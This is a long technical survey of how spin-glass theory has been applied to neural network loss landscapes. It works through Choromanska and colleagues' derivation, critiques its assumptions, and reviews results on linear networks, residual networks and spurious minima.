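In 1993 Cugliandolo and Kurchan solved the equations for descent with added noise, called Langevin dynamics, in the limit of infinitely many dimensions. According to *Spectral Gap Bounds for Langevin Dynamics in Mixed Spherical Spin Glasses* (Badiei Khuzani, 2026), they found that the energy relaxes towards the threshold rather than the ground state. The longer the system runs, the more slowly it moves, which physicists call aging, but it never settles. Its overlap with any configuration it has passed through, including the starting one, eventually falls to zero.

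Their solution relied on assumptions about how the influence of the system's past states fades. Sellke (2023) has since proved the energy prediction in *The Threshold Energy of Low Temperature Langevin Dynamics*, showing that the dynamics reaches exactly −E∞ in the limit of low temperature. The proof, like the original solution, concerns times that do not grow with N.

Experiments by Choromanska and colleagues fit this picture. They ran stochastic gradient descent on spin glasses from 1,000 random starting points in each of several dimensions between 25 and 500. In low dimensions, many runs ended in poor minima. As the dimension rose, the final energies clustered more tightly around −E∞.

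The threshold is not a peculiar weakness of gradient descent. In *Aging Phase Diagram and Exact Asymptotic Energies of Mixed Spherical Spin Glasses* (2026), Lang, Citro and colleagues compare descent with the lowest energy that any known algorithm can reach in a time that grows only as a power of N. For a model with covariance N·f(R) this algorithmic bound is

E_alg = −∫ √f″(q) dq, with q running from 0 to 1.

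For f(q) = qᵖ, the integral equals −E∞. Huang and Sellke proved that when f contains only even powers, no stable algorithm (one whose output changes only in proportion to small changes in the coefficients) can do better than the integral's value. Researchers conjecture the same for other mixtures.

Waiting longer does not help much either, because moving from the deepest minimum to an unrelated one requires climbing at least as high as the lowest saddle of index 1. The barrier is therefore at least N(E₀ − E₁), about 0.004N for p = 3 and 0.043N for p = 10. For even p of 4 or more, Badiei Khuzani uses this difference to derive a lower bound on the relaxation time of the noisy dynamics. At low temperature, that time grows exponentially with N.

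In this model, random starts lead to the same energy but to unrelated places on the sphere. This happens whether or not that energy is close to the ground state. With p = 100, the final energies would be just as consistent across runs as with p = 3, but all of them would be 27 per cent short of the ground state. The sum of valleys, in which every run ended at nearly the same poor value, is a more artificial example of the same behaviour.

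The dynamical solution follows two quantities through time, the overlap between configurations at different times and the response to a small push, without counting critical points. It ends at the same energy that counting gives. This agreement supports using counts to predict where descent ends, but it comes from a model with a very special structure.

### Mixed models

Adding a single term of a different degree is enough to break Euler's identity. The radial slope can then vary at a given energy, so the energy no longer fixes the position of the semicircle. Minima above the threshold become exponentially rare, as in the Gaussian field, instead of being suppressed by a factor of exp(−cN²).

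An equal mixture of degrees 3 and 4 has f(q) = (q³ + q⁴)/2. The formulas of Lang and colleagues give −1.690 as the energy where descent from a uniformly random start ends. Typical critical points change from saddles to minima at the same energy, so counting critical points still predicts where descent stops. The algorithmic bound is slightly lower, at −1.700, so a more elaborate algorithm could reach an energy about half a per cent below that of descent.

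For other mixtures the agreement fails. With 90 per cent of the weight on degree 2 and 10 per cent on degree 9, the usual threshold formula predicts −1.678, but descent cannot go below the algorithmic bound of −1.591. Lang and colleagues resolve the contradiction with a solution in which the system relaxes on many separate timescales and ends at about −1.590. Their derivation assumes a particular hierarchy among these timescales and a rule for choosing between competing solutions. Numerical solutions of the full equations for two mixtures, including this one, slowly approach the predicted form.

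In all these cases the system's state stops depending on its uniformly random start, so every run from such a start still ends at the same energy. Other kinds of starting configuration can lead to lower energies. Folena, Franz and Ricci-Tersenghi (2020) let a mixed system settle at a moderate temperature and then removed all noise, so descent began at fairly low energy. It ended below the threshold, in a state that appeared to depend on where it began. They integrated the equations only up to times of about a thousand, too short to show that this dependence was permanent.

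Citro and Ricci-Tersenghi (*Strong ergodicity breaking in dynamical mean-field equations for mixed p-spin glasses*, 2025) extended the calculation to times of about a million for the equal mixture of degrees 3 and 4. They started the system just above the mode-coupling temperature, below which the equilibrium dynamics of such models freezes. The energy there is about −1.24, nearly three quarters of the way to the threshold. The overlap with the starting configuration levelled off at 0.658. The system continued to age, but within a region that shrank with time.

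Memory persists only below a certain starting temperature, as Lang, Sachdev and Diehl (2025) found with a different numerical method in *Numerical renormalization of glassy dynamics*. For the same mixture they identify three ranges:

- From starts more than about 4 per cent above the mode-coupling temperature, the system forgets its start and reaches the threshold energy.
- From somewhat cooler starts, it ages but retains some overlap with its start, and ends below the threshold.
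- From the coolest starts, it settles into a minimum near its start without aging.

The middle range appeared in every mixed model tested and is absent from the pure ones. Its upper limit depends on the mixture, and for equal parts of degrees 3 and 9 it is about 25 per cent above the mode-coupling temperature. The final energy in mixed models therefore depends on the distribution of starting points, even where it does not depend on which point is drawn.

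## How a ReLU network was turned into a spin glass

The results on spherical spin glasses apply to neural networks only if a network's loss resembles a spin glass's energy. To argue that it does, Choromanska and colleagues rewrote a network's output step by step until it had the form of the p-spin energy. The first step is exact, but the others rely on assumptions, some of which contradict how a layered network works.

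The network sorts inputs into two classes and has a single output. Each unit is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It computes a weighted sum of the values it receives, then applies σ(x) = max(0, x), so it passes on a positive sum unchanged and otherwise outputs 0. The units have no biases, the adjustable constants that most real networks add to each sum. The network has H layers of weights and therefore H − 1 hidden layers.

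The running example is a network with 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units each and one output. It has H = 3 and 100·100 + 100·100 + 100 = 20,100 weights.

### From layers to paths

A signal can travel from an input to the output along many paths, each passing through one unit per layer. If every unit on a path is on, meaning that its total is positive, the path contributes its input multiplied by all the weights along the way. If any unit is off, the path contributes nothing. For the example network,

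Y = q Σ xᵢ A_ijk u_ij v_jk w_k

where q is a fixed scaling factor, i labels the input, and j and k label the units in the two hidden layers. The letters u, v and w stand for the weights of the three layers, and A_ijk is 1 if the path is active and 0 otherwise.

We can check this on a smaller network. Suppose it has two inputs, 3 and 1, and two hidden units with incoming weights (1, −1) and (−1, 2). The first unit receives 3 − 1 = 2, so it is on, and the second receives −3 + 2 = −1, so it is off. If the first unit's outgoing weight is 0.5, the output is 2·0.5 = 1. The two paths through that unit contribute 3·1·0.5 = 1.5 and 1·(−1)·0.5 = −0.5, which also add up to 1.

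This rewriting holds for any ReLU network without biases. The example network has 100·100·100 = 1,000,000 paths, 10,000 from each input. When every A is fixed, the output is a polynomial of degree 3 in the weights, like the energy of a spin glass with p = 3. But the A's depend on the inputs and the weights. If the two inputs of the small network swap values, the first hidden unit switches off and the second switches on. Changing the weights can have the same effect, so the polynomial differs from one region of weight space to another.

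### Replacing the switches with coin flips

To remove this complication, Choromanska and colleagues treat each A as the toss of a biased coin that comes up 1 with the same probability ρ for every path, regardless of the inputs. Averaging over the tosses replaces every A by ρ:

average of Y = qρ Σ xᵢ u_ij v_jk w_k

In a real network, the inputs and weights completely determine each path's A. Paths through the same unit also switch off together, so their A's are not independent. Averaging over A removes the switches, which were the only nonlinear part of the network. This leaves a deep linear network, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix.

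In *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (2021), Baskerville, Keating and colleagues looked for coin-like behaviour in real networks. They used a five-layer fully connected network and a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters. The inputs were either random noise or MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each unit, they recorded the share of examples that switched it on. If all units behaved like identical coins, nearly every unit's share over 10,000 examples would be within one percentage point of the same value.

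For ReLU networks, the share of examples that turned a unit on generally varied widely from unit to unit. The clearest exception was an untrained, fully connected network given noise as input. The coin model did better when Baskerville and colleagues measured the share of units that were on for each example, which varied little in most cases. They conclude that some realistic cases clearly violate the assumption. Even a good match would have supported it only weakly, because the test compares only averages, and units can have equal averages without being independent.

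### Giving each path its own input

In a real network, all 10,000 paths that start at the same input carry the same number. Choromanska and colleagues instead give each path an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. In the example, this replaces 100 numbers with a million independent random ones. They acknowledge that this ignores strong dependencies, and justify it on the grounds that there was no theory either with or without those dependencies.

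The independence assumption is stronger than the Gaussian one. No fully connected network with more than one path per input can satisfy it, whatever the data. The Gaussian assumption is false for real images, but training a network on Gaussian noise would satisfy it.

### Merging the weights

The polynomial still has 20,100 variables, and each term takes one variable from each layer. But in a spin glass, every spin can multiply every other spin and itself. Removing this difference takes two more assumptions.

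The redundancy assumption is that the network would work almost as well if its weights shared only s different values. Choromanska and colleagues cite experiments in which up to 95 per cent of a large network's weights were redundant. They also prove that if the reduced network classifies at most a fraction ε of the examples differently than the original, the signs of the two networks' outputs have a correlation of at least (1 − 2ε)/(1 + 2ε). For ε = 0.05, this bound is about 0.82.

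The uniformity assumption is that the unique weights are spread evenly, so that every ordered combination of H of them occurs on about the same number of paths. If the actual path counts stay within a factor c of the even spread, the correlation with the perfectly even network is at least 1/c². This bound falls quickly as c grows, to 0.25 at c = 2.

Next they set the number of unique weights to

Λ = (number of paths)^(1/H).

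The number of ordered combinations of weights then equals the number of paths, and each combination occurs once. The example network has a million paths, so Λ, the cube root of that number, is 100. The spin glass therefore has 100 spins, although the network has 20,100 weights. Half a per cent of the weights must be enough to replace the full set, whereas 95 per cent redundancy would leave about 1,000 weights.

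The uniformity condition holds exactly if every unit in the network, including the output unit, has the same 100 incoming weights in some order. Each triple of weights then occurs on exactly one path. But trained networks depend on their units responding to different things, and units that can differ only in the order of their weights have much less freedom to respond differently.

If all layers except the output have the same width, Λ equals that width. The number of critical points is then exponential in the width, which is roughly the square root of the number of weights. In the example, the leading term gives about 2⁵⁰, or 10¹⁵, critical points. If each of the 20,100 weights were a separate spin, the same term would give about 10³⁰²⁵.

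Choromanska and colleagues tested redundancy by training a network on part of MNIST with each weight limited to three values, equally spaced between −1 and 1. Accuracy fell by less than 2.5 per cent. Training chose which of the fixed values each weight took, whereas the derivation fixes which weights are equal and lets their shared values vary. The experiment is therefore good evidence that networks do not need finely tuned weights, but it does not test the step in the derivation.

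A more basic difficulty is that the correlation bounds compare outputs at given weights, while the argument depends on comparing critical points. Forcing weights to be equal restricts the loss to a small slice of weight space, and a minimum within that slice need not be a minimum of the whole loss. For example, x² − y² has a saddle at the origin, but that point is a minimum along the line y = 0. So even if the reduced network made exactly the same predictions, its critical points could have a different index in the full network.

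### The sphere and the loss

The last condition on the weights is that the sum of their squares is constant, which places them on a sphere. Weight decay penalizes large weights but still lets this sum change during training, though Baskerville and colleagues consider the sphere easy to justify as a form of weight decay.

The derivation also needs the sphere because its treatment of the absolute error relies on the simplified network having a largest possible output, S. Choromanska and colleagues write this loss as |Y_t − Y|, where Y_t is the correct output, and set Y_t to S for one class and −S for the other. The output can never go past either target, so the loss is just S − Y or S + Y. They also consider the hinge loss max(0, 1 − Y_t Y), with Y_t equal to 1 or −1. In ordinary training, this loss is zero for any example that the network gets right by a sufficient margin, but they replace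 the maximum with another coin flip, independent of the output.

Either way the loss becomes a constant plus or minus a multiple of the output. Without the sphere, such a loss would have no lowest value, because scaling up the weights could make it as negative as one liked. Dropping the constants leaves

L(w) = Λ^(−(H−1)/2) Σ X_{i₁…i_H} w_{i₁} ⋯ w_{i_H},

where each index runs from 1 to Λ and the X's are independent standard normal numbers. This is exactly the energy of the spherical p-spin glass with p = H and N = Λ. The theorems about its minima and saddles then apply, provided that Λ is large.

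### What becomes of the labels and the data

The targets do not appear in this formula. The loss contains +Y for one class and −Y for the other, but these have the same distribution because Y is a sum with Gaussian coefficients. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, points out that the loss therefore does not depend on the targets, and that the nonlinearity has also disappeared.

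The number of training examples doesn't matter in the model either. The formula describes the loss on one random input. Averaging it over m independent inputs replaces each coefficient with the average of m normal numbers, which is also normal but has a standard deviation smaller by a factor of √m. This makes the whole landscape shallower without changing the statistics of its critical points. In the model, a million examples are therefore as easy to fit as one, and the ratio of weights to examples, which matters a great deal in real training, has no effect.

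These omissions are serious for a theory of learning. Learning means finding a rule that connects inputs to answers, and the formula gives the same landscape whether or not such a rule exists. It therefore cannot show why networks that reach similar training losses also do similarly well on new examples, which was part of what Choromanska and colleagues set out to explain.

Baskerville and colleagues offer a partial defence. They argue that many features of training are much the same for all data sets, so a model with random data could still capture them, and that physicists have often learned from quite unrealistic models. The similarity of final training losses could be one such feature. Even so, one would want the landscape's complexity to come from the network rather than from the simplifications.

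A short calculation suggests that it comes from the simplifications. Suppose one accepts the coin flips, the linear loss and the sphere, but lets paths share their inputs as they do in reality, and leaves all 20,100 weights free. For any data set, the average loss is then a constant minus a multiple of

zᵀ U V w,

where U and V are the matrices of first- and second-layer weights, w is the vector of output weights, and z is the average of the inputs after multiplying each by its label, 1 or −1. As long as z is not zero, this expression has only three values at critical points on the sphere: the largest possible, the smallest possible, and zero. Where it is zero, the loss can be neither at a local minimum nor at a local maximum. The expression is linear in each weight separately, so its average over any small ball around such a point is also zero, and there must be both higher and lower values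 nearby.

In this version, every local minimum is global. The exponentially many separate minima appear only after the inputs become independent across paths or the weights merge, and these two steps take the formula furthest from a real network.

### Networks with one hidden layer

A network with one hidden layer has H = 2, so the derivation gives a quadratic function on a sphere, which has only 2Λ critical points. The complexity, ½ ln(H − 1), is 0. Only two of the critical points, w and −w, are minima, and both are global. The threshold energy equals the ground state energy (both are −√2 per spin), so the band of low minima has zero width.

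For comparison with the spin glass, Choromanska and colleagues trained only networks with one hidden layer, of 25 to 500 units, to classify MNIST images reduced to 10 × 10 pixels. If we ignore that telling ten digits apart takes more than one output, the formula gives Λ = √(100·25) = 50 for the smallest network and about 224 for the largest. The corresponding landscapes would have only about 100 and 450 critical points, and gradient descent from almost any start would reach a global minimum.

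In the experiments, small networks often ended at poor losses, and the results became more consistent as the networks grew. Choromanska and colleagues took this as agreement with the spin-glass theory, since their simulated spin glasses showed the same trend. But the derivation implies that these networks have no poor minima at any size, so it cannot explain why the small ones did worse. The trend may well be real and important, but it must have a cause other than a layered band of minima.

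### The open problem and a partial answer

Later in 2015, Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous presented *Open Problem* at the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT). They invited other researchers to strengthen the connection by removing some of the assumptions, which they considered worth pursuing because their experiments suggested a real link. They listed seven assumptions, and Kawaguchi describes two of them, A5u and A6u, as unrealistic.

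| Label | Assumption | Does Kawaguchi's result need it? |
|---|---|---|
| A1p | Every path is active with the same probability | Yes |
| A2p | The inputs are Gaussian | No |
| A3p | The network needs only a few unique weights | No |
| A4p | The unique weights are spread evenly | No |
| A5u | Whether a path is active does not depend on the inputs | Yes |
| A6u | Different paths have independent inputs | No |
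| A7p | The weights lie on a sphere | No |

Kawaguchi removed five of the seven and needed only weaker versions of the other two. His version of the loss covers a whole data set, keeps the targets, and allows several outputs. He uses the squared error, with the average over coin flips taken first:

L = ½ ‖average of Y over the coin flips − target‖²

Averaging turns the ReLU network into a deep linear one. Kawaguchi had proved that, under mild conditions on the data, every local minimum of a deep linear network's squared error is global, so the same holds for the averaged ReLU network.

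The remaining assumptions remove the nonlinearity, so the result is effectively about linear networks. Even with random switches, it does not describe the usual loss. The average squared error equals the squared error of the average output plus the variance of the output, and Kawaguchi's loss omits the variance, which also depends on the weights. Kawaguchi says the work only partially addresses the open problem and that a gap between theory and practice remains.

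This gap matters because making a linear network even slightly nonlinear can produce spurious minima, as *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* (2018) shows.

Kawaguchi's result is stronger than the spin-glass one in that it rules out spurious minima altogether, but it does not strengthen the case for the spin-glass picture. The open problem was to establish a firmer link between networks and spin glasses. Removing assumptions instead led to a landscape without the exponentially many spurious minima that spin glasses have for H ≥ 3. If the coin-flip assumption is right and networks are otherwise as they are in practice, the spin-glass description of their minima is wrong.

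### Other activation functions

Baskerville and colleagues extended the derivation from ReLU to any activation function, the function a unit applies to its total, that straight-line segments can approximate well. A ReLU has two segments, one flat and one with slope 1, and the derivation chooses between them at random. For a function with five segments, the random choice has five possible outcomes. A segment whose line does not pass through the origin also adds a constant inside the network. These constants start new paths that begin at a hidden unit and contain fewer weights.

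After the averaging, the loss is the old spin-glass energy plus a non-random polynomial of lower degree. The polynomial affects only the factors in front of the exponential, so the complexity stays the same, but the layers at the bottom of the landscape become slightly less distinct in the proof. Choromanska and colleagues have only minima between the energies −E₀ and −E₁, while the extended result also allows saddles of index 1 and 2 there.

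The spin-glass landscape barely depends on the activation function, which Baskerville and colleagues see as both good and bad for the analogy. An argument that worked only for ReLU would have been worrying, but the choice of activation function can make a large difference to training in practice.

### Depth

Becker, Zhang and Lee (2018), in *Geometry of energy landscapes and the optimizability of deep neural networks*, used the same derivation to ask why deep networks train better than shallow ones. They varied the number of layers while keeping the number of weights fixed. Deeper networks must therefore be narrower, so Λ falls as the degree H rises. They found that the number of critical points first increases with depth and then decreases, and concluded that very deep networks are easier to train because they have fewer critical points to get stuck in.

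Their formula for the number of critical points is ((H − 1)^Λ − 1)/(H − 2), which tends to Λ as H approaches 2. It counts w and −w as one point and comes from Bézout's theorem, which counts complex solutions as well as real ones. But weights are real, and the average number of real critical points grows only as (H − 1)^(Λ/2), roughly the square root of their count. Both counts follow the same trend with depth and peak at about eight layers.

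Minima follow a different trend. For a network with a million weights, the leading terms from the theorems of Auffinger and colleagues give:

| Layers of weights H | Spins Λ | Critical points | Minima | Gap between threshold and ground state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 0% |
| 3 | 707 | 10¹⁰⁶ | 10⁴ | 1.4% |
| 4 | 577 | 10¹³⁸ | 10¹² | 3.5% |
| 10 | 333 | 10¹⁵⁹ | 10⁴³ | 11% |
| 40 | 160 | 10¹²⁷ | 10⁶¹ | 22% |
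| 100 | 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 10⁵⁸ | 27% |

As depth increases from 10 to 40 layers, the number of critical points falls by a factor of 10³², but the number of minima rises by a factor of 10¹⁸. Typical minima also lie further above the lowest one with depth. Gradient descent gets stuck in minima much more easily than at saddles, so the same model could equally well be used to argue that deeper networks are harder to train.

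Becker and colleagues give two other reasons why depth might help. In the model, minima are closer together in deeper networks. Lower minima are also narrower, which makes them harder to find, but the difference in width shrinks with depth. They tested both predictions on ten small data sets, comparing networks with two and six hidden layers and 726 weights each, and found qualitative agreement. (The article gives both networks 22 units per hidden layer, but the deeper one must have had 11 to have 726 weights.) They did not count critical points in real networks because they considered it too difficult.

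### Residual networks

A residual network has connections that skip layers, which make very deep networks much easier to train. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (Littwin and Wolf, 2016) applied the path argument to a network in which a signal can skip any layer after the first. Paths then have different lengths, so the output is a sum of polynomials of different degrees. Under the same assumptions as before, which Littwin and Wolf say "do not hold", the loss becomes the energy of a mixed spin glass.

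In a network with p layers, the weight of the terms of degree r is proportional to

C(p − 1, r − 1) βʳ,

where β increases with the size of the network's weights. The binomial coefficient counts the ways to choose which layers a path does not skip. For large p nearly all the weight is on degrees close to pβ/(1 + β). With a common way of choosing the initial weights, β equals the probability ρ that a unit is on. If ρ is one half, a network with 100 layers starts out with a landscape like that of a plain network with about 33. As training makes the weights larger, β grows and the longer paths become more important.

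Littwin and Wolf also show that the pure p-spin glass has the most low-index critical points of any mixture with degrees up to p. A residual network should therefore have fewer such points than a plain network of the same depth. The complexity of minima is 1.32 per spin for degree 100 and about 0.79 for degree 33.

This extension is more informative than the one for activation functions because it connects a design choice that matters in practice to a change in the landscape. It also weakens part of the original argument, because in mixed spin glasses the threshold is a less sharp barrier to high minima and does not always predict where descent ends.

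### Sparse random weights

In *On the Energy Landscape of Deep Networks* (2015), Chaudhari and Soatto tried to avoid assuming that paths are independent. In their network, each weight is zero with high probability and otherwise random. With p hidden layers of n units, a unit has on average only n^(1/p) non-zero weights, or 10 out of 1,000 when p = 3. Paths can still depend on one another, but they argue that in such a sparse network the dependent paths contribute little to the loss.

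Chaudhari and Soatto make other assumptions instead. Their units output 0 or 1, so the exact network has no useful gradient. They again assume the label is random. The spins are the discrete values that the weights can take, which they then treat as continuous variables on a sphere. Trained weights also need not look like independent random draws, so assuming independent weights instead of independent paths does not obviously make the model more realistic.

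They used the model mainly to design a training method. A spin glass in a strong enough random magnetic field has only one minimum, because the field adds a linear term that overwhelms the rest of the energy. Their method, AnnealSGD, adds a fixed random vector to the gradient and gradually shrinks it during training. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, this reduced a convolutional network's test error, averaged over two runs, from 8.42 to 7.95 per cent. With new noise drawn at every step instead, the error was 8.16 per cent.

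The improvement is modest and may have little to do with the number of minima. Chaudhari and Soatto note that the added vector makes gradients larger early in training, which alone could help in a very deep network. They describe their sparse model as very different from convolutional networks and recommend spin glasses "at least as a loose source of inspiration".

### Where the assumptions stand

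None of these extensions removed the coin flips or the random data. Huang and Deng single out two assumptions as unverified, variable independence and parametric redundancy. Calling independence unverified is generous, because paths in a layered network share inputs by construction. The redundancy assumption is more open. Large networks clearly have more weights than they need, but nobody has shown that merging the weights preserves the number or type of critical points.

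Another approach is to make assumptions about the Hessian directly instead of deriving a formula for the loss. Baskerville's (2023) thesis, *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks*, first extends the spin-glass model to generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces artificial examples and another tries to tell them from real ones. It then studies the spacing between neighbouring eigenvalues, which follows the same statistical law for many kinds of large random matrices, even when their overall eigenvalue distributions are very different. Baskerville found this law in the Hessians of real networks and used it as the starting assumption for a more general model. Real networks can satisfy this assumption, unlike the assumption that paths are independent.

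## What has been proved about the critical points of actual networks

Real networks have exponentially many critical points for reasons unrelated to spin glasses. One reason is that hidden units are interchangeable. In a network with a single hidden layer of K tanh units, swapping all the incoming and outgoing weights of two units leaves the network's function unchanged. So does reversing the sign of all of one unit's weights, because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x) and the sign changes in its incoming and outgoing weights cancel. The units can be ordered in K! ways and their signs chosen in 2^K ways, so a critical point has K!·2^K copies, counting itself, unless some of its units are idle or duplicates. For K = 10, that is about 3.7 billion.

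All the copies have the same loss and the same index, because swaps and sign changes only rearrange and reflect the axes of weight space. Training is also equally likely to reach each copy if each layer's initial weights are drawn independently from one distribution that is symmetric around zero. Symmetry therefore multiplies the number of minima by billions without affecting how well training turns out. However, the spin-glass argument requires minima that are not copies of each other to have similar losses, and symmetry does not show that they do.

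The spin glass has far fewer critical points than the network it came from. The one derived from the network with two hidden layers of 100 ReLU units has about 10¹⁵. In the network itself, swapping units within layers alone gives (100!)² copies of a typical critical point, or about 10³¹⁶.

Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged, whereas reversing the signs of those weights can change it. Because of this rescaling, the critical points usually form continuous families instead of isolated points, so it makes more sense to count the families.

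### Linear networks

By the late 1980s, simulations had convinced several researchers that local minima were not a serious problem for descent, but no mathematical result supported them. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, supplied one for networks with linear units and a single hidden layer. The simplest case is the linear autoencoder, which has to reproduce its m inputs after passing them through k hidden units, with k smaller than m. Its loss is

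L = ‖X − W₂W₁X‖²,

where the columns of X are the training examples and W₁ and W₂ are the two weight matrices.

The solution depends on the principal directions of the data. The first is the direction in which the data vary most, the second is the direction perpendicular to it in which they vary most, and so on. Let λᵢ be the amount of variation along direction i (an eigenvalue of XXᵀ), and suppose the λ's are all positive and different. At every critical point, the network reproduces the data perfectly along some set of at most k principal directions and discards the rest. The loss is the sum of the discarded λ's. Every such set has its own family of critical points.

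With 20 directions and 10 hidden units, the number of sets is

C(20,0) + C(20,1) + … + C(20,10) = 616,666.

Only the family that keeps the ten largest λ's is a minimum, and it is global. The others are all saddles. To see why, suppose the network keeps direction uᵢ but discards a direction uⱼ with a larger λ. Tilting uᵢ slightly towards uⱼ, to (uᵢ + εuⱼ)/√(1 + ε²), changes the loss by

−(λⱼ − λᵢ) · ε²/(1 + ε²),

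which is negative however small ε is. If the network keeps fewer than ten directions, it has spare capacity and can lower the loss by starting to pick up a discarded one.

Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, turned this argument into an exact formula for the index. If the network keeps ℓ directions, with ranks i₁ < … < i_ℓ, the index is

(i₁ − 1) + (i₂ − 2) + … + (i_ℓ − ℓ) + (k − ℓ)(m − ℓ).

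Every term except the last counts the pairs of a kept direction and a better discarded direction. The last term counts the pairs of a unit of spare capacity and a discarded direction. For example, let the λ's be 20, 19, …, 1. The network has 400 weights.

| Directions kept | Loss | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 (global minimum) | 55 | 0 |
| 1 to 9, and 11 | 56 | 1 |
| 2 to 11 | 65 | 10 |
| 1 to 5 only | 120 | 75 |
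| 11 to 20 | 155 | 100 |
| None | 210 | 200 |

The index rises with the loss. When the network keeps ten directions, the relation is linear, with the index equal to the loss minus 55. In a Gaussian field, the index fraction initially grows as the 3/2 power of the height above the critical energy. The highest saddle, where all the weights are zero, has an index fraction of one half.

The straight line comes from the even spacing of the λ's, so the relation between index and loss depends on the data even in this very simple network. Suppose instead that each λ is half the one before, starting from ½, so that they add up to almost 1. Keeping directions 1 to 5 and 16 to 20 gives a saddle of index 50 whose loss is only 0.03 above the minimum. Keeping directions 2 to 11 gives a saddle of index 10 whose loss is 0.50 above the minimum. Baldi remarks in *Linear Learning* that lower saddles are harder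 to escape because fewer directions lead down from them. This is true along any downhill sequence of saddles, where each improvement reduces the index, but not necessarily for two arbitrary saddles.

Frye (2020), in *Finding Critical and Gradient-Flat Points of Deep Neural Network Loss Functions*, used the exact solution for a smaller autoencoder, which has 2,517 families of critical points, to test programs that search for such points numerically.

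Weight decay reduces the number of families. Kunin and colleagues show that if the penalty is c times the sum of the squared weights, the network can use only directions with λ greater than c. In the example with λ's from 20 to 1, c = 10.5 leaves ten usable directions and 1,024 families. If c is more than 20, the only critical point is at zero weights. Adding a steep enough bowl to a Gaussian field also leaves only one critical point.

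Gradient descent with small enough steps converges to a global minimum from every starting point, apart from exceptional ones that lead exactly to a saddle. Like large networks in the spin-glass argument, the linear autoencoder has exponentially many saddles with high loss, and training reaches the same loss from almost every starting point. But it has no band of nearly equivalent minima, because it has only one minimum up to symmetry.

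### Deeper linear networks

Baldi and Hornik expected the main features of this landscape to survive with several hidden layers. In *Linear Learning*, Baldi argued that one can multiply together the matrices before the narrowest layer, and separately those after it, which leaves a network with one hidden layer and no spurious minima. The argument has a gap because small changes to the separate matrices do not always produce every small change in their product.

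Kawaguchi proved in 2016 that, for linear networks of any depth and any layer widths, every critical point of the squared error is either a global minimum or a saddle. The theorem, which also covers the averaged ReLU network, assumes that there are no more outputs than inputs, that XXᵀ and XYᵀ have full rank (Y holds the targets), and that YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹XYᵀ has distinct eigenvalues. Ordinary data usually meet these conditions.

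Depth does change the saddles. With one hidden layer, the Hessian at every saddle has at least one negative eigenvalue. With two or more hidden layers, some saddles have none. Three weights in a row are enough to show this. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a, b and c in turn, and its loss is

L = ½(abc − 1)².

The loss ½(abc − 1)² has zero gradient at a = b = c = 0. Its Hessian is also zero there, because the lowest-order term that depends on the weights is −abc, which is cubic. The origin is still a saddle, because setting all three weights to a small positive number lowers the loss. With only two weights, the loss ½(ab − 1)² has a Hessian with eigenvalues 1 and −1 at the origin, and the negative eigenvalue shows that the loss decreases in some direction.

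In any linear network with two or more hidden layers, the point where all the weights are zero has the same loss as a network that always outputs zero, but its Hessian has no negative eigenvalues (index 0). A critical point with high loss can therefore have index 0 without being a minimum. In the random functions behind the spin-glass argument, this happens with probability zero. Kawaguchi shows that such saddles occur only where the product of the matrices between the first and last layers has lost rank.

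### Single neurons with many minima

Nonlinear units make spurious minima possible. The proof by Auer, Herbster and Warmuth in *Exponentially Many Local Minima for Single Neurons* relies on the logistic function, whose output stays between 0 and 1. For a neuron with one weight, the squared error on any single example levels off as the weight grows. Auer and colleagues choose examples whose inputs have very different sizes. Each example's error then dips at a different weight and is nearly flat around the other dips, so n examples give n local minima.

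If each example given to a neuron with d inputs has only one non-zero input, the loss is a sum of d separate functions of one weight each. The number of minima of the loss is then the product of the numbers of minima of these functions.

The same neuron has a convex loss on the same examples if cross-entropy, now the standard loss for classification, replaces the squared error. Even with the squared error, there are no spurious minima if some weight vector fits all the examples. The exponential number of minima therefore comes from the combination of neuron, loss and data. Auer and colleagues left open whether natural data could produce so many minima.

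*On the Quality of the Initial Basin in Overspecified Neural Networks* (2015) extends the construction to a single ReLU neuron with d weights and 2^d minima. Each weight has a good valley on one side of zero and a bad one on the other. The loss at a minimum is the average loss of the valleys its weights are in. The chance of starting in the region that leads to the best minimum falls exponentially with d.

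This is essentially the earlier sum of valleys, but as the loss of an actual neuron on contrived data. If d is large and each initial weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, nearly all training runs end at about the same poor loss.

### Wide networks and inherited critical points

Ding, Li and Sun (2019), in *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations*, prove that a network can have spurious minima even when it has enough units to fit any data. One of their constructions uses a single hidden layer of sigmoid (logistic) units, with at least as many units as training examples. If the inputs all differ, such a network can reach zero loss whatever the targets are. Yet for almost any inputs, there are targets for which the network also has a local minimum with positive loss.

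At this minimum, all the hidden units have identical incoming weights, so the wide network behaves like a network with one unit. With these targets, moving the units slightly apart in any way does not lower the loss. The theorem does not establish how often training would end there, and a random start practically never makes all the units identical.

Duplicate units also help explain how the number of critical points grows with width. At a critical point of a network with r hidden units, we can replace one unit with two copies that have the same incoming weights and whose outgoing weights add up to the original one. The wider network computes the same function, and its gradient is still zero however the outgoing weight is split between the copies. Each critical point of the narrow network therefore becomes a flat subspace of critical points in the wide one.

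To count these subspaces for a network of width m, assign each of the m units to one of the r original units, leaving none of the originals out. The number of ways is

G(r, m) = Σ (−1)^i C(r, i)(r − i)^m, with i running from 0 to r.

Suppose a task needs five hidden units for zero loss. In a network with exactly five, the global minimum has G(5,5) = 120 copies, while each critical point of a four-unit network gives G(4,5) = 240 subspaces. At width 20, the global minimum gives about 9 × 10¹³ subspaces, compared with 1.1 × 10¹² for each four-unit critical point. For large m, G(r, m) grows roughly as r^m, so the subspaces from solutions with more distinct units eventually outnumber those from solutions with fewer.

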